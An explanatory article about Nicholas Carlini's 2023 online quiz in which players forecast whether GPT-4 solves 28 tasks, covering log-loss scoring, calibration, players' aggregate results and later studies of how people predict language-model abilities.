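# Nicholas Carlini's 2023 quiz on forecasting what GPT-4 can do

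## What is the quiz, and what does a player do?

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023) is an online quiz by Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on machine-learning security. It consists of 28 tasks for GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. For each task, players state the probability that GPT-4 gets it right. At the end, they receive a score based on the probabilities they gave to what GPT-4 actually did.

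Carlini put the quiz online in August 2023, five months after GPT-4 came out. He was then a researcher at Google DeepMind, and in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025) he wrote that he would join the rival laboratory Anthropic the following week. On the quiz's opening page, he says he made it because many people talk confidently about what language models can and cannot do, and some even about what they could never do. His impression was that most of these people did not know what the models of the day were capable of, so he invites readers to "put yourself to the test." He gives no evidence for this impression there, but the quiz can provide some because it compares each player's forecasts with everyone else's.

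In 2025, Carlini looked back at talks he gave between roughly 2018 and 2021 and described how he had been confidently wrong about language models. He had treated them as "fun toys", perhaps useful for a single narrow job such as translation, but never as general-purpose tools. GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM did not change his mind. It had seemed obvious to him that a system trained only to predict the next piece of text would not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and he was fairly certain that it would not form any internal model of the world. These mistakes were about future models, whereas the quiz covers GPT-4, which already existed.

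### One round, step by step

The first question is "What is the capital of France?", and the reference answer, "Paris", appears below it. The player therefore only has to judge whether GPT-4 will get the question right. The player enters a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means that GPT-4 has no chance of answering correctly and 1 means that it is certain to. The entry starts at 0.5, which means that success and failure are equally likely. In the instructions, Carlini warns players against overconfidence.

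A player who enters 0.97 is predicting that GPT-4 gets questions like this one right about 97 times in a hundred. After the player submits a number, the quiz shows GPT-4's answer and whether it was correct, then moves to the next task. The quiz scores each forecast with log-loss, a penalty that rises steeply as the player puts more confidence in the wrong outcome.

Players see the answers one at a time, so they can learn as they go. By the last task, they have seen GPT-4 succeed or fail 27 times. This may not help them much, because GPT-4's result on one task can be a poor guide to its result on another, even when both tasks are about the same game.

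After the last task, the player sees a result page, where Carlini names two things he hopes players have learned and considers equally important. The first is what models like GPT-4 can do. The second is how well calibrated the player is, meaning how closely the player's stated probabilities match how often the player is right. A player can do well on one and badly on the other. Someone who knows they know little about GPT-4 will stay close to 0.5, and may be well calibrated without having shown any knowledge of the model. A player who usually picks the right side but always enters 0 or 1 is overconfident, despite knowing a good deal about GPT-4. Each result page has its own address, so results are easy to share. A university course set the quiz as a lab exercise in 2025.

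### The 28 tasks

The first task, which asks for the capital of France, is easy. The result page lists every task under a short name (the first is mistakenly called "Capital of Paris"). The names suggest a wide range of subjects, though a few don't make clear what the task is.

| Kind, going by the name | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Facts | Capital of Paris; US state population; Seconds Trivia; Bushu-suru |
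| Calculation and logic | Integration by parts; Restaurant bill; Timezone travel; Card deck puzzle |
| Drawing | US flag drawing; Drawing hello; ASCII hello |
| Board games | Tic-tac-toe best move; Tic-tac-toe game; Chess best move |
| Words and writing | Crossword clues; Wordle; Words from letters; Elemental sentence; Turing poem |
| Code | JavaScript removal; Base-64 encoded python |
| Theory of mind | GPT-2 theory of mind |
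| Security | Prompt injection |
| Not clear from the name | Happy Birthday; Pancakes ingredients; Car clusters; When rabbits eat bears; Password |

Integration by parts is a standard technique in first-year calculus that replaces an integral with one that is easier to solve. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. Prompt injection is an attack on a language model in which someone plants instructions in text the model will read, hoping it will follow them instead of its user's. Base-64 is a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, which a person would normally need a program to decode.

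For several of these kinds of task, difficulty for humans is an unreliable guide to difficulty for a language model, because the model handles them in an unusual form. GPT-4 receives text as tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, so it has no direct access to the single letters that matter in a puzzle such as Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden five-letter word. GPT-4 at launch could also output only text, so it could draw a flag only by writing code that draws one or by arranging typed characters into a picture.

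Two tasks about tic-tac-toe show how close together a success and a failure can lie. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, set them side by side in a passage reproduced in the blog post *chatGPT 4o Leaves Ethan Mollick in the Dust* (2025). In one, GPT-4 gets a game in progress and has to name the best next move for O. In the other, it has to write a complete web page, in working JavaScript, on which a person can play tic-tac-toe against the computer. Carlini sets four rules for the page:

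- The computer goes first.
- The person moves by clicking on a square.
- The computer plays perfectly and so never loses.
- If someone wins, the page announces who.

GPT-4 wrote a working page in one go but failed on the single move. It put O in the middle square of the top row, which Mollick calls "a clearly wrong answer".

The diagram in the blog post shows the mistake. X holds both bottom corners and the middle square on the right, and O holds the centre and the top right corner. X is about to complete the bottom row, so O has to play in the bottom middle square. GPT-4's move gives O two squares in the middle column, but X then takes the bottom middle square and wins. The diagram is ChatGPT's transcription of the puzzle and could contain an error, but it is consistent with Mollick's verdict. You can check an answer like this by looking at the board, but checking the web page takes more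 work, because someone has to run the code and play against it, and it breaks the third rule if the computer can lose even one game.

Most people would expect the opposite result, since many children can block a row and few adults can program. A likely explanation is that GPT-4 had to spot the threat itself to choose the single move, but did not have to play tic-tac-toe to write the web page. A program can play perfectly by trying every possible continuation. Nine squares can fill up in at most 9! = 362,880 different orders, few enough for a computer to search quickly. GPT-4 only had to write such a search, which is a common programming exercise that probably appears many times in its training text, and the browser would run it.

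Mollick does not make clear whether these two answers are the ones in the quiz or come from a separate run of GPT-4. The difference could matter because GPT-4 normally chooses its words partly at random and may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Carlini's result page divides the tasks into those that GPT-4 could solve and those that it could not, so a player who correctly judged that GPT-4 succeeds at a task seven times in ten would still see only a yes or no. He does not explain there or on the opening page how many times he ran each task, what settings he used, or how he graded open-ended work such as a poem or a drawing. If he ran each task only once, chance determined some of the outcomes.

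Carlini also invites players to send in questions that show surprising strengths or weaknesses in GPT-4, and says he might add the ones he agrees with.

### A fixed model, not future progress

A player predicts what the launch version of GPT-4 did on each question. Because those results already exist, the quiz can settle each forecast in seconds, and knowing how much money AI companies plan to spend or what their researchers are working on doesn't help the player.

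Carlini built a separate application for forecasting the future of AI, in which people record their beliefs and keep track of them. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he argued that the field was moving much faster than many people had expected. He added that people find it hard to remember what they thought was impossible a few years earlier, or what they thought would be trivial but is still unsolved.

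Carlini's own forecasts in that area were deliberately vague. In March 2025 he wrote that he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if five years brought only cheaper and somewhat better versions of existing models. He expected something in between. Much depended on questions that testing existing models cannot settle, such as whether training data or funding would run out and whether models could help train their successors.

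Carlini uses the American space programme to show how a trend can mislead. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the four years after that. An observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a base on the moon, but within another five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. Players of the quiz don't face the risk of a trend reversing, because they are predicting answers that GPT-4 already gave in 2023.

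The quiz accordingly tests only part of the talk that provoked it. To say that language models could never do something is to make a claim about every future model, and 28 answers from GPT-4 cannot refute that. For claims of this kind Carlini suggests another test, which is to name in advance a specific line that one believes language models cannot cross, and to admit the error if they cross it. He offers four candidates:

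- Language models cannot generalise from a small amount of data.
- They cannot produce anything more intelligent than the data they learned from.
- They cannot reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead.
- They cannot generate new knowledge.

By March 2025 he considered all of these partly wrong already except the last, which he found hard even to state precisely.

GPT-4's answers in the quiz are fixed, but the models that players use every day keep changing. Carlini has since added a warning to the opening page that the questions concern GPT-4 "as it was immediately at launch" and that current models probably behave very differently. For example, *chatGPT 4o Leaves Ethan Mollick in the Dust* records that in April 2025 GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, found the blocking move in the bottom row of the tic-tac-toe position. Anyone who takes the quiz now has to forecast what an older model could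 do, and habits that help with guesses about current models can mislead them.

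## How are the forecasts scored?

Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the player gave to what actually happened. If a player enters p as the probability that GPT-4 gets a task right, then:

- loss = −ln(p) if GPT-4 got it right
- loss = −ln(1 − p) if GPT-4 got it wrong

The player's score is the average of the 28 losses, and lower is better.

| Probability given to what happened | Log-loss |
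|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 |

A player who leaves every entry at 0.5 scores 0.69 whatever GPT-4 does. Getting this score requires no knowledge of GPT-4, so it is a natural baseline, and Carlini uses it as one on the result page.

Greater confidence adds more to the player's loss if they are wrong than it removes if they are right. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.59 if the player has picked the right side and raises it by 1.61 if not. The imbalance gets much larger towards the ends of the scale. Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses the same score with the sign reversed. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of going from 99% to 99.9%, where the forecaster gains 0.009 if right and loses another 2.3 if wrong.

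### Why it pays to report a real belief

A simpler rule would be to award players the probability they gave to the true outcome, but that rule rewards exaggeration. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die. Someone who knows that the chance of a six is about 17% would average 0.72 points by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%. Log-loss removes this incentive. Let b be the player's real belief that GPT-4 will succeed and q the number they enter:

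Expected loss: L(q) = −b ln(q) − (1 − b) ln(1 − q)

Slope: L′(q) = (q − b) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below b and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at q = b. A player who believes the probability is 0.8 expects a loss of 0.50 by entering 0.8, and entering 0.99 raises it to 0.93. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the result for the logarithmic score to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good.

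### The cap

Pure log-loss has no upper limit. If a player enters 1 and GPT-4 fails, the player has given the true outcome a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite. The quiz still accepts 0 and 1 as answers.

The quiz probably avoids infinite losses by treating an answer of 0 as 0.001 and an answer of 1 as 0.999. Two anonymous result pages are public, and neither shows a loss above 6.908, which is −ln(0.001). One of them has three losses of that size. It also has ten losses of 0.001, which is −ln(0.999), where an uncapped answer of 1 would have given 0. However, Carlini doesn't state this rule on these pages, and the player could have typed 0.001 and 0.999. Metaculus limits its yes-or-no forecasts to the same range.

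A cap slightly weakens the incentive to report honestly. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet*, a paper on training language models to forecast events, that the logarithmic score is no longer exactly proper when the probabilities have a floor. If the quiz limited only the penalty for a miss and let a correct answer of 1 score a perfect 0, a player who was 99.8% sure would do slightly better on average by entering 1. If the cap works at both ends, as the ten losses of 0.001 suggest, that player has no reason to exaggerate. The only effect is that the score can't distinguish between beliefs above 0.999, or between beliefs below 0.001.

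The cap has a bigger effect on the averages. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which deals with the confidence that AI agents report, sets its limit at one in a million, so a single loss can reach 13.8, twice the apparent maximum in the quiz. The cap strongly affects the average of anyone who enters 0 or 1 and is wrong.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Well-calibrated forecasters are right about 70% of the time when they claim 70% confidence, and overconfident ones are right less often. In his 2024 essay on forecasting, Carlini says that attaching probabilities to beliefs is useful in practice because people who turn out to be wrong can then see whether they were confident or only guessing.

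Overconfidence can cost a player more than ignorance would. Take someone who picks the right side on 70% of tasks but always claims to be 95% sure. Each correct pick costs 0.051 and each wrong one 2.996:

0.7 × 0.051 + 0.3 × 2.996 ≈ 0.93

That is worse than the 0.69 from answering 50% every time, even though this player clearly knows something about GPT-4. If the player had made the same picks but claimed 70% confidence each time, the average would have been 0.61. The player could have overstated their confidence, up to about 86%, and still beaten the constant 50% answer.

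### Two players

The two public result pages list every loss, which is enough to calculate the probability each player gave to the true outcome. The figures below come from those lists. They include the Brier score, a common alternative to log-loss. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). It cannot exceed 1, and as with log-loss, lower is better.

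| | Player A | Player B | Constant 50% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with the right side favoured | 15 of 28 | 14 of 28 | none favoured |
| Average confidence in the favoured side | 83% | 74% | 50% |
| Largest single loss | 6.908 | 2.313 | 0.693 |
| Average log-loss | 1.23 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Average Brier score | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Player A's losses add up to 34.5. Three of them, on the tasks "Happy Birthday", "Base-64 encoded python" and "US state population", are at the cap of 6.908 and make up 60% of the total. The other 25 answers have an average loss of 0.55, which is lower than the loss from answering 50% every time.

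Player A's three large losses came from a habit of overconfidence, not just bad luck. Player A went to the end of the scale on 13 tasks, claiming near certainty, but was right on only ten of them, or 77%. Those ten are the losses of 0.001 among the other 25 answers. Had player A claimed 77% confidence on all 13 tasks, their overall average would have been about 0.74, which is a large improvement but still slightly worse than leaving every answer at the default.

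Player B made no such miss. Their largest loss was 2.313, on the best move in tic-tac-toe, where they gave the true outcome about a 10% chance. But they did poorly across the whole quiz. They favoured the right side on exactly half the tasks, no better than chance, with an average confidence of 74%.

Player B did much better than player A on log-loss but slightly worse on the Brier score. Their ranking therefore depends on how heavily the scoring rule weighs a few extreme misses. Both players scored worse under both rules than they would have by answering 50% to every question.

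### The rest of the feedback

The result page also has a sentence on the player's confidence. Carlini tells player A that they are "highly over-confident" and would have scored better with the same accuracy if they had been significantly less confident. Player B did better on log-loss but gets a harsher message, that they are "wildly over-confident" and should be massively less confident.

A histogram compares the player's calibration with everyone else's. Zero means perfect calibration, negative values mean overconfidence and positive values mean underconfidence. Carlini gives no formula for this measure, so it is hard to say how much worse "wildly" is than "highly". The measure is evidently not just average confidence minus the share of tasks on which the player favoured the right side, because that gap is larger for player A (29 percentage points) than for player B (24). Any measure of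 calibration from 28 answers is rough, because a player gives only a few answers at each level of confidence.

The page then gives the player a grade based on rank and shows the share of players with a better log-loss. It also shows the rank and grade the player could have had with better calibration. This comparison separates the two lessons Carlini wants to teach. If the hypothetical rank is much higher than the real one, the player's main problem was their confidence rather than their knowledge of GPT-4. Two charts show the probabilities the player gave to the tasks that GPT-4 solved and to those it did not.

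Small differences in rank on the quiz are weak evidence of who knows GPT-4 better. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how often a worse forecaster outscores a better one by luck. If every event is a fair coin toss, and one forecaster knows this while another is always ten percentage points off, the worse forecaster still has about a 16% chance of coming out ahead over 100 questions. The same reasoning gives about 29% for 28 questions.

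MacKay also points out that rewards based on rank can undo the incentive to be honest, since someone who is trailing may gain by making bolder forecasts than they believe. Grading on a curve has this flaw in principle, but few players have much reason to exploit it because only a joke grade is at stake.

### Is the penalty too harsh for a casual game?

Spencer Greenberg faced this question when he designed an app for practising calibration. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) lists several objections to plain log-loss. One very bad answer can permanently ruin a score, which discourages beginners, who are bound to give some. A few outliers can dominate comparisons between people. Greenberg also speculates that players may become too timid after a huge loss.

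The first objection is only partly right. A single miss at the cap adds as much loss as ten answers of 50%, but a player can still match the constant 50% answer by averaging a loss of 0.46 on the other 27 tasks, which is what they would get by giving the truth a 63% chance each time. Three such misses alone bring the average over all 28 tasks to 0.74, so player A would have finished behind the constant answer even with 25 perfect forecasts.

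The objection about outliers is more serious. A single answer at the end of the scale changes a player's average by a quarter of a point depending on whether GPT-4 succeeded, and that may have been partly due to chance.

Greenberg kept the logarithm despite his objections, but softened it. His app limits confidence to 99%, gives zero points for a 50% answer to a true-or-false question, and awards at most 10 points for a correct answer. The largest possible loss is still about 57 points. He set the limit partly because learning to be calibrated about one-in-a-thousand events would take an unrealistic number of practice rounds. This reason is even stronger for a 28-question quiz, which is too short for anyone to show that 99.9% confidence is justified. With Greenberg's limit, player A's average would have been 0.99 instead of 1.23, still worse than player B's.

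There are good arguments for the harshness. Greenberg notes that the sum of the losses measures how probable the forecaster's answers made the whole set of results, if the tasks are independent. By that measure, answering 50% every time made GPT-4's actual results about 85 times as probable as player B's forecasts did, and more than three million times as probable as player A's. MacKay defends even the infinite penalty by comparing it to gambling, where someone who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt and can't keep playing. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that the rule gives forecasters a reason to think carefully before they call something extremely unlikely.

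That last reason applies especially well to this quiz, because a flat "GPT-4 can't do that" amounts to a forecast of 0. If GPT-4 then succeeds, the Brier penalty for a forecast of 0 is only about 1.2 times the penalty for a forecast of 0.1. Under log-loss with the apparent cap, it is three times as large.

Casual players can also enjoy a harsh scoring rule. MacKay's mathematics department at the University of York runs prediction tournaments for football championships, and after 2014 it switched from the Brier score to the logarithmic score. Some players then gave one result a probability of 100% near the end, were wrong, and finished with a score of minus infinity, which MacKay considers an amusing benefit.

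The penalty seems right for teaching players about their own overconfidence, particularly with a cap and nothing at stake. The opening page could prepare them better, because it includes a warning against over-confidence but doesn't explain how large the penalty for a confident miss is. Log-loss alone is less useful for comparing players. Adding a Brier score would show whether someone did badly throughout, like player B, or lost most of their points on three answers, like player A.

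## How well did people predict GPT-4, experts included?

Players did badly on average. For each task, the result page on Carlini's site gives the mean log-loss of the other players. In July 2026 these 28 figures averaged 1.40, about twice the 0.69 that a player gets by answering 50% every time. Players' mean loss was below 0.69 on only two tasks, the capital of France and integration by parts.

The last column of the table converts each average loss into a probability, e^(−loss). This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that players gave to what GPT-4 actually did. If every player had given the true outcome that probability, the average loss would have been the same.

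| Task | Average other loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII hello | 2.394 | 9% |
| Tic-tac-toe best move | 2.219 | 11% |
| Drawing hello | 2.143 | 12% |
| JavaScript removal | 2.074 | 13% |
| Words from letters | 1.978 | 14% |
| Timezone travel | 1.862 | 16% |
| Restaurant bill | 1.809 | 16% |
| Prompt injection | 1.791 | 17% |
| Happy Birthday | 1.780 | 17% |
| When rabbits eat bears | 1.686 | 19% |
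| Bushu-suru | 1.561 | 21% |
| Elemental sentence | 1.545 | 21% |
| Seconds Trivia | 1.543 | 21% |
| Card deck puzzle | 1.498 | 22% |
| Wordle | 1.476 | 23% |
| Chess best move | 1.393 | 25% |
| GPT-2 theory of mind | 1.264 | 28% |
| Car clusters | 1.230 | 29% |
| Crossword clues | 1.183 | 31% |
| Password | 1.016 | 36% |
| Pancakes ingredients | 0.997 | 37% |
| US state population | 0.942 | 39% |
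| Base-64 encoded python | 0.901 | 41% |
| Tic-tac-toe game | 0.834 | 43% |
| US flag drawing | 0.727 | 48% |
| Turing poem | 0.719 | 49% |
| Integration by parts | 0.558 | 57% |
| Capital of Paris | 0.118 | 89% |

The mean across all 28 tasks is 1.40, which is equivalent to a probability of about 25%. The figures had hardly changed since March 2026, when the mean was the same and no task's average differed by more than 0.022.

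### Which tasks were hard to predict

The subject of a task is a poor guide to how well players predicted GPT-4's result. Two of the three highest losses are for "ASCII hello" and "Drawing hello", which sound like drawing tasks, but "US flag drawing" has one of the lowest. Players predicted fairly well on integration by parts and badly on a restaurant bill. Their loss was higher for finding the best move in tic-tac-toe than in chess, a far more complicated game. When the tasks are grouped by subject, as far as their names allow, drawing has the highest average loss (1.75) and factual questions the lowest (1.04), but the spread within each of these two groups is wider than the gap between their averages.

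Players also did much worse on the single tic-tac-toe move, where their average loss was 2.219, than on the web page that plays the game, where it was 0.834. A player who favors the correct outcome loses at most 0.69, and one who favors the wrong outcome loses at most 6.91 (the apparent cap). At least about 25% of players must therefore have favored the wrong outcome for the move, compared with a minimum of only 2% for the web page. In Mollick's example, GPT-4 wrote the page and got the move wrong. If it did the same in the quiz, at least about a quarter of players thought GPT-4 would probably find the move.

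The averages show no sign that players' forecasts improved as they saw more of GPT-4's answers. If the result page lists the tasks in the order of play, the mean is 1.29 for the first 14 tasks and 1.51 for the last 14. But the later tasks may be harder to predict, so players could still have learned something.

### What an average of 1.40 can mean

A few very large losses can account for much of an average log-loss, so the mean doesn't show that most players did worse than the constant 50% answer. Here are three imaginary groups of players, each with a mean of about 1.4. "Near certainty" means an answer at one of the apparent limits, 0.001 or 0.999.

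| Group | Answers that favour the right side | Players who do worse than the constant 50% answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the true outcome 25% on every task | 0% | 100% |
| Everyone claims near certainty on every task and is right on four in five | 80% | 100% |
| 27% of players claim near certainty on every task and are right on half; the others claim 65% confidence and are right 65% of the time | 61% | 27% |

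Players in the second group know GPT-4 quite well, and nearly three-quarters of players in the third group beat the constant answer. The third group is plausible, because if its very confident players are all wrong on the same tasks, the averages for single tasks range from 0.47 to 2.34. That is close to the range in the real data, excluding the task about the capital of France.

The mean does set a lower limit on the share of players who did worse than 50–50. That share is smallest if those players lost the maximum on every task and everyone else scored 0.693:

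0.114 × 6.908 + 0.886 × 0.693 ≈ 1.40

Assuming everyone answered all 28 tasks, at least about 11% of players did worse than the constant answer, and the true figure could be as high as 100%.

Carlini's result page does report this share, as the percentage of people who would have done better by leaving every answer at the default of 50%. The page seems to fill in the number when someone opens it, and saved copies leave it blank. Players who have quoted it are hard to find, so the most useful single figure about the quiz is missing from the public record. *Subpar Forecasting, 2024*, which describes an informal yearly forecasting contest, shows why both the mean score and the share below the baseline are worth reporting. A confident miss in that contest can score minus infinity, so the organisers leave one such player out of the mean and separately report how many players fell below the 50%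 baseline.

Players A and B had average losses of 1.23 and 0.85, both better than the mean. Player B had a lower loss than average on 24 of the 28 tasks, and player A did on 22, despite three losses at the cap. We would expect this if a minority of huge losses pulls the averages up, but two players are too few to establish that.

An average of losses can also hide what players knew as a group. The organisers of the contest in *Subpar Forecasting, 2024* entered a synthetic player called Averagey McAverageface, whose forecast on each question is the average of everyone else's. It beat ChatGPT that year, once the organisers set aside a question about that very match. A player of this kind can never do worse than the average loss of the people it copies. If p is the probability that each person gives to the true outcome, then:

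−ln(average of p) ≤ average of −ln(p)

The gap can be very large. Suppose a different fifth of the second imaginary group is wrong on each task. The average forecast then gives the true outcome a probability of about 80% every time and has a loss of 0.22, while each player has a loss of 1.38. The real players may also have predicted GPT-4 well as a crowd, but checking this would require everyone's individual forecasts, which the result page does not include.

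### Overconfident, but in which direction?

The mean loss of 1.40 shows that players, taken together, were overconfident on these 28 tasks. If their answers had been well calibrated overall, their average loss would have been at most 0.69, because calibrated answers lose most at 50% confidence. Underconfident players would have lost even less than calibrated ones who stated the same probabilities. The mean doesn't show whether the overconfidence was widespread or came from a minority.

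The losses don't show whether players overrated or underrated GPT-4. A player who gives GPT-4 a 90% chance and sees it fail gets a loss of 2.303, and so does a player who gives it 10% and sees it succeed. The charts of solved and unsolved tasks on a player's result page don't show this either, because they include only that player's forecasts.

Latent Space's *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, a 2024 podcast interview with Carlini, gives some idea of the opinions he had in mind. He had read many claims that all programmers would be obsolete by 2024, and many others that language models could do nothing useful. In his view, most people who write about these models take one side or the other without looking at what is true. If the quiz's players came from both camps, both would have large losses, and the average would combine them.

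### How the choice of tasks affects the result

Carlini does not explain on the opening or result page how he chose the 28 tasks. When he invites readers to send in more, he asks for "surprising capabilities or weaknesses in GPT-4". If he chose the original tasks the same way, the quiz would make almost anyone look overconfident.

To see how strong this effect can be, imagine someone who makes 1,000 forecasts about ordinary tasks, claims 95% confidence each time and is right on 950. This person is perfectly calibrated. Now someone else builds a 28-question quiz from 13 of the 50 misses and 15 of the successes:

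(13 × 2.996 + 15 × 0.051) / 28 ≈ 1.42

The forecaster is predicting the same way as before, but the average score is now as bad as the real one. In the extreme case, the quiz could consist only of questions the forecaster got wrong, since any forecaster who isn't all-knowing gets some wrong.

Selection probably doesn't explain everything. Nobody is surprised that GPT-4 can name the capital of France, and a task that surprises Carlini may not surprise every player. But selection alone could produce a mean of 1.40, so the figure isn't a valid measure of how well people predict GPT-4 in everyday use.

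Carlini later built a benchmark that would suit that purpose better. He and the hosts of Latent Space describe it as a set of tasks for which he had needed AI, turned into tests that a computer can grade. One task is to write a C program that draws an American flag. Forecasts on tasks like these would at least show how well people can predict a model's usefulness for one person's real work. In the same interview, he calls the 2023 quiz "a fun demo", and its averages can't support strong conclusions.

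### Who the players were

The players are volunteers who came across a machine-learning security researcher's website and chose to take the quiz, so they probably know more about AI than the general public. People who enjoy testing themselves may also differ from those whose confident talk prompted the quiz.

The result page does not give the number of players, but the small changes in the averages between March and July 2026 suggest at least a few hundred. The largest change was on the restaurant bill task, where the average rose by 0.022. If there were already about 230 players, one new player with a miss at the cap would have raised it by that much. If more than one person took the quiz in those months, the total is probably larger. With that many players, random variation is unlikely to explain a mean of twice the baseline. A large number of players does not correct for self-selection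 or for having only 28 tasks.

Joke answers may also have caused some large losses. The question about the capital of France offers a rough check, because anyone who gave GPT-4 no chance of answering it was presumably joking or had misread the scale. The average loss on that question is 0.118, so at most 1.7% of players can have received the maximum loss. This suggests that few people entered nonsense at the start of the quiz. Some may have grown careless later, but that would be hard to detect because a careless zero on a difficult task looks the same as a sincere one.

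The averages also appear to mix people who played at very different times. Mistakes that players made in 2026, when GPT-4 was three years old, may be weak evidence of how well people understood it when it was new.

### Did experts do badly too?

The published data do not show how well experts predicted GPT-4. The result page gives one average per task for all other players, with no breakdown by profession or experience, and the opening page does not ask for either. Experts are presumably among the players, but their scores could be almost anything. Suppose they make up 5% of the total. The overall mean is consistent with experts averaging an excellent 0.40 and everyone else 1.45, but also with experts averaging a terrible 2.40 and everyone else 1.35.

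Any scores that well-known AI researchers have published are hard to find. Even a handful would be weak evidence of how well experts predicted GPT-4, because people choose whether to share a score after seeing it, and those who are proud of theirs have more reason to share.

Carlini's own remarks do not show how well experts predicted GPT-4. On the opening page, he gives his impression of "most people" who make confident claims, but he does not say how many of them are experts. In his 2024 essay on forecasting, he says that many people he speaks with have very confident opinions about the future of AI, and that five years earlier they would have been just as confident and completely wrong. As a researcher at a leading laboratory, he presumably speaks with many experts, so this is some evidence about them, but it comes from memory and concerns predictions about future models. The same is true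 of the mistakes he admits making.

It may also be a mistake to treat experts as a single group. Carlini writes that he is the sceptic among San Francisco alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Average programmers see him as "the crazy one" because he thinks language models may soon be strictly better at programming than those programmers are. Both groups have relevant expertise, but they might well make opposite mistakes about GPT-4. An average loss for "experts" would hide that difference, just as the overall average does.

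There is better evidence that experts misjudged the speed of progress. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. *ai forecasting two years in* (2023) discusses a forecasting tournament that did separate AI experts from "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record of prediction. Participants predicted the scores that future models would reach on standard tests. An expert could underestimate how quickly models would improve and still know very well what GPT-4 could do once it was out. Someone could also predict a model's average test score without knowing whether it would find the right square in tic-tac-toe.

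Carlini could have learned more about experts by adding one optional question about players' experience with language models. His 2024 forecasting questionnaire has three optional fields, visible only to him, that he collects for "aggregate statistics". With a similar field in the quiz, he could have compared experts with other players on the same 28 tasks, and compared both groups with answering 50% on every task. His choice of tasks would not have much affected the comparison between experts and other players, as long as the surprising tasks surprised both groups equally.

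## Do later studies find the same difficulty?

In November 2024, Carlini followed the quiz with a survey of about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. For half of them, readers gave the probability that something would happen. For the rest, they gave a 90% confidence interval, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini wanted predictions specific enough for events to refute, such as that an AI system will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley, rather than vague ones like "AIs will be as smart as PhDs."

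When Carlini analysed the answers in early 2025, he found that the intervals were far too narrow. On a question about competitive programming, at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the outcome. Suppose five people answer 20 to 40 and another five answer 60 to 80. If the result is 30, five of them are wrong, and if it is 50, all ten are. If everyone's 90% intervals were calibrated on questions like this, about nine in ten would contain the result. When no possible result lies in more than half of the intervals, we can tell before 2027 that the group is overconfident, but we need the actual result to tell which respondents were wrong. One question also doesn't show that the respondents were overconfident across the whole survey, because the same people may have given very wide intervals elsewhere.

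Carlini promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to tell them how their predictions were holding up. Public grading of the answers is hard to find.

In March 2025 Carlini argued that everyone should have "wide error bars" about language models. He wrote that physics explains why no tower or hot air balloon will reach the moon, but that no comparable law limits language models. Some people were saying that progress had stalled at GPT-4 shortly before OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's r1 showed that models could improve by training on their own outputs. But GPT-4.5, which had just come out, was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Carlini still believed that something fundamental would end the exponential growth, but had "no earthly idea" what. As part of his argument, he said that he had been wrong about language models himself and had changed his mind.

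Although his error bars were wide, he made a definite bet. He offered to write a paper with anyone who could name a set of tasks that people find trivial and that no model would solve in the near future. He thought there was about a 70% chance that models would solve the tasks within a year or two.

Carlini also mentions that researchers have declared tasks impossible for language models, and that in several cases an existing model could already do them. Like players of the quiz, these researchers misjudged what existing models could do, and several experiments have since studied how people make this mistake.

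### How people guess what a model can do

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates from paid online participants, using 16,347 questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

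For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they could be wrong. People who saw a model solve a puzzle about football players swapping positions became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but Meta's Llama-2 70B solved the first and failed the second.

To compare eight real models, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to imitate the participants and estimate what they would believe. If b is the estimated belief that a model will succeed, and y is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the score over many questions is:

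Σ [y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / Σ [y + α(1 − y)]

The weight α sets how much the model's wrong answers count. With α = 1, right and wrong answers count equally, which suits a user who relies on the model whenever success seems more likely than not. Setting α = 99 suits a user who wants 99% confidence before relying on it. A constant belief that the model has a 50% chance of success scores 0.5 with either weight.

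GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at the first setting, 0.569, and the lowest at the second, 0.379. The second setting puts almost all the weight on questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.379 means the estimated belief in GPT-4's success averaged a little over 60% on questions it failed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the evidence that size matters is weak, because the best score at the second setting was 0.392, only 0.013 higher than GPT-4's, and the estimates come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. Participants also never forecast GPT-4 by name, whereas players of the quiz do.

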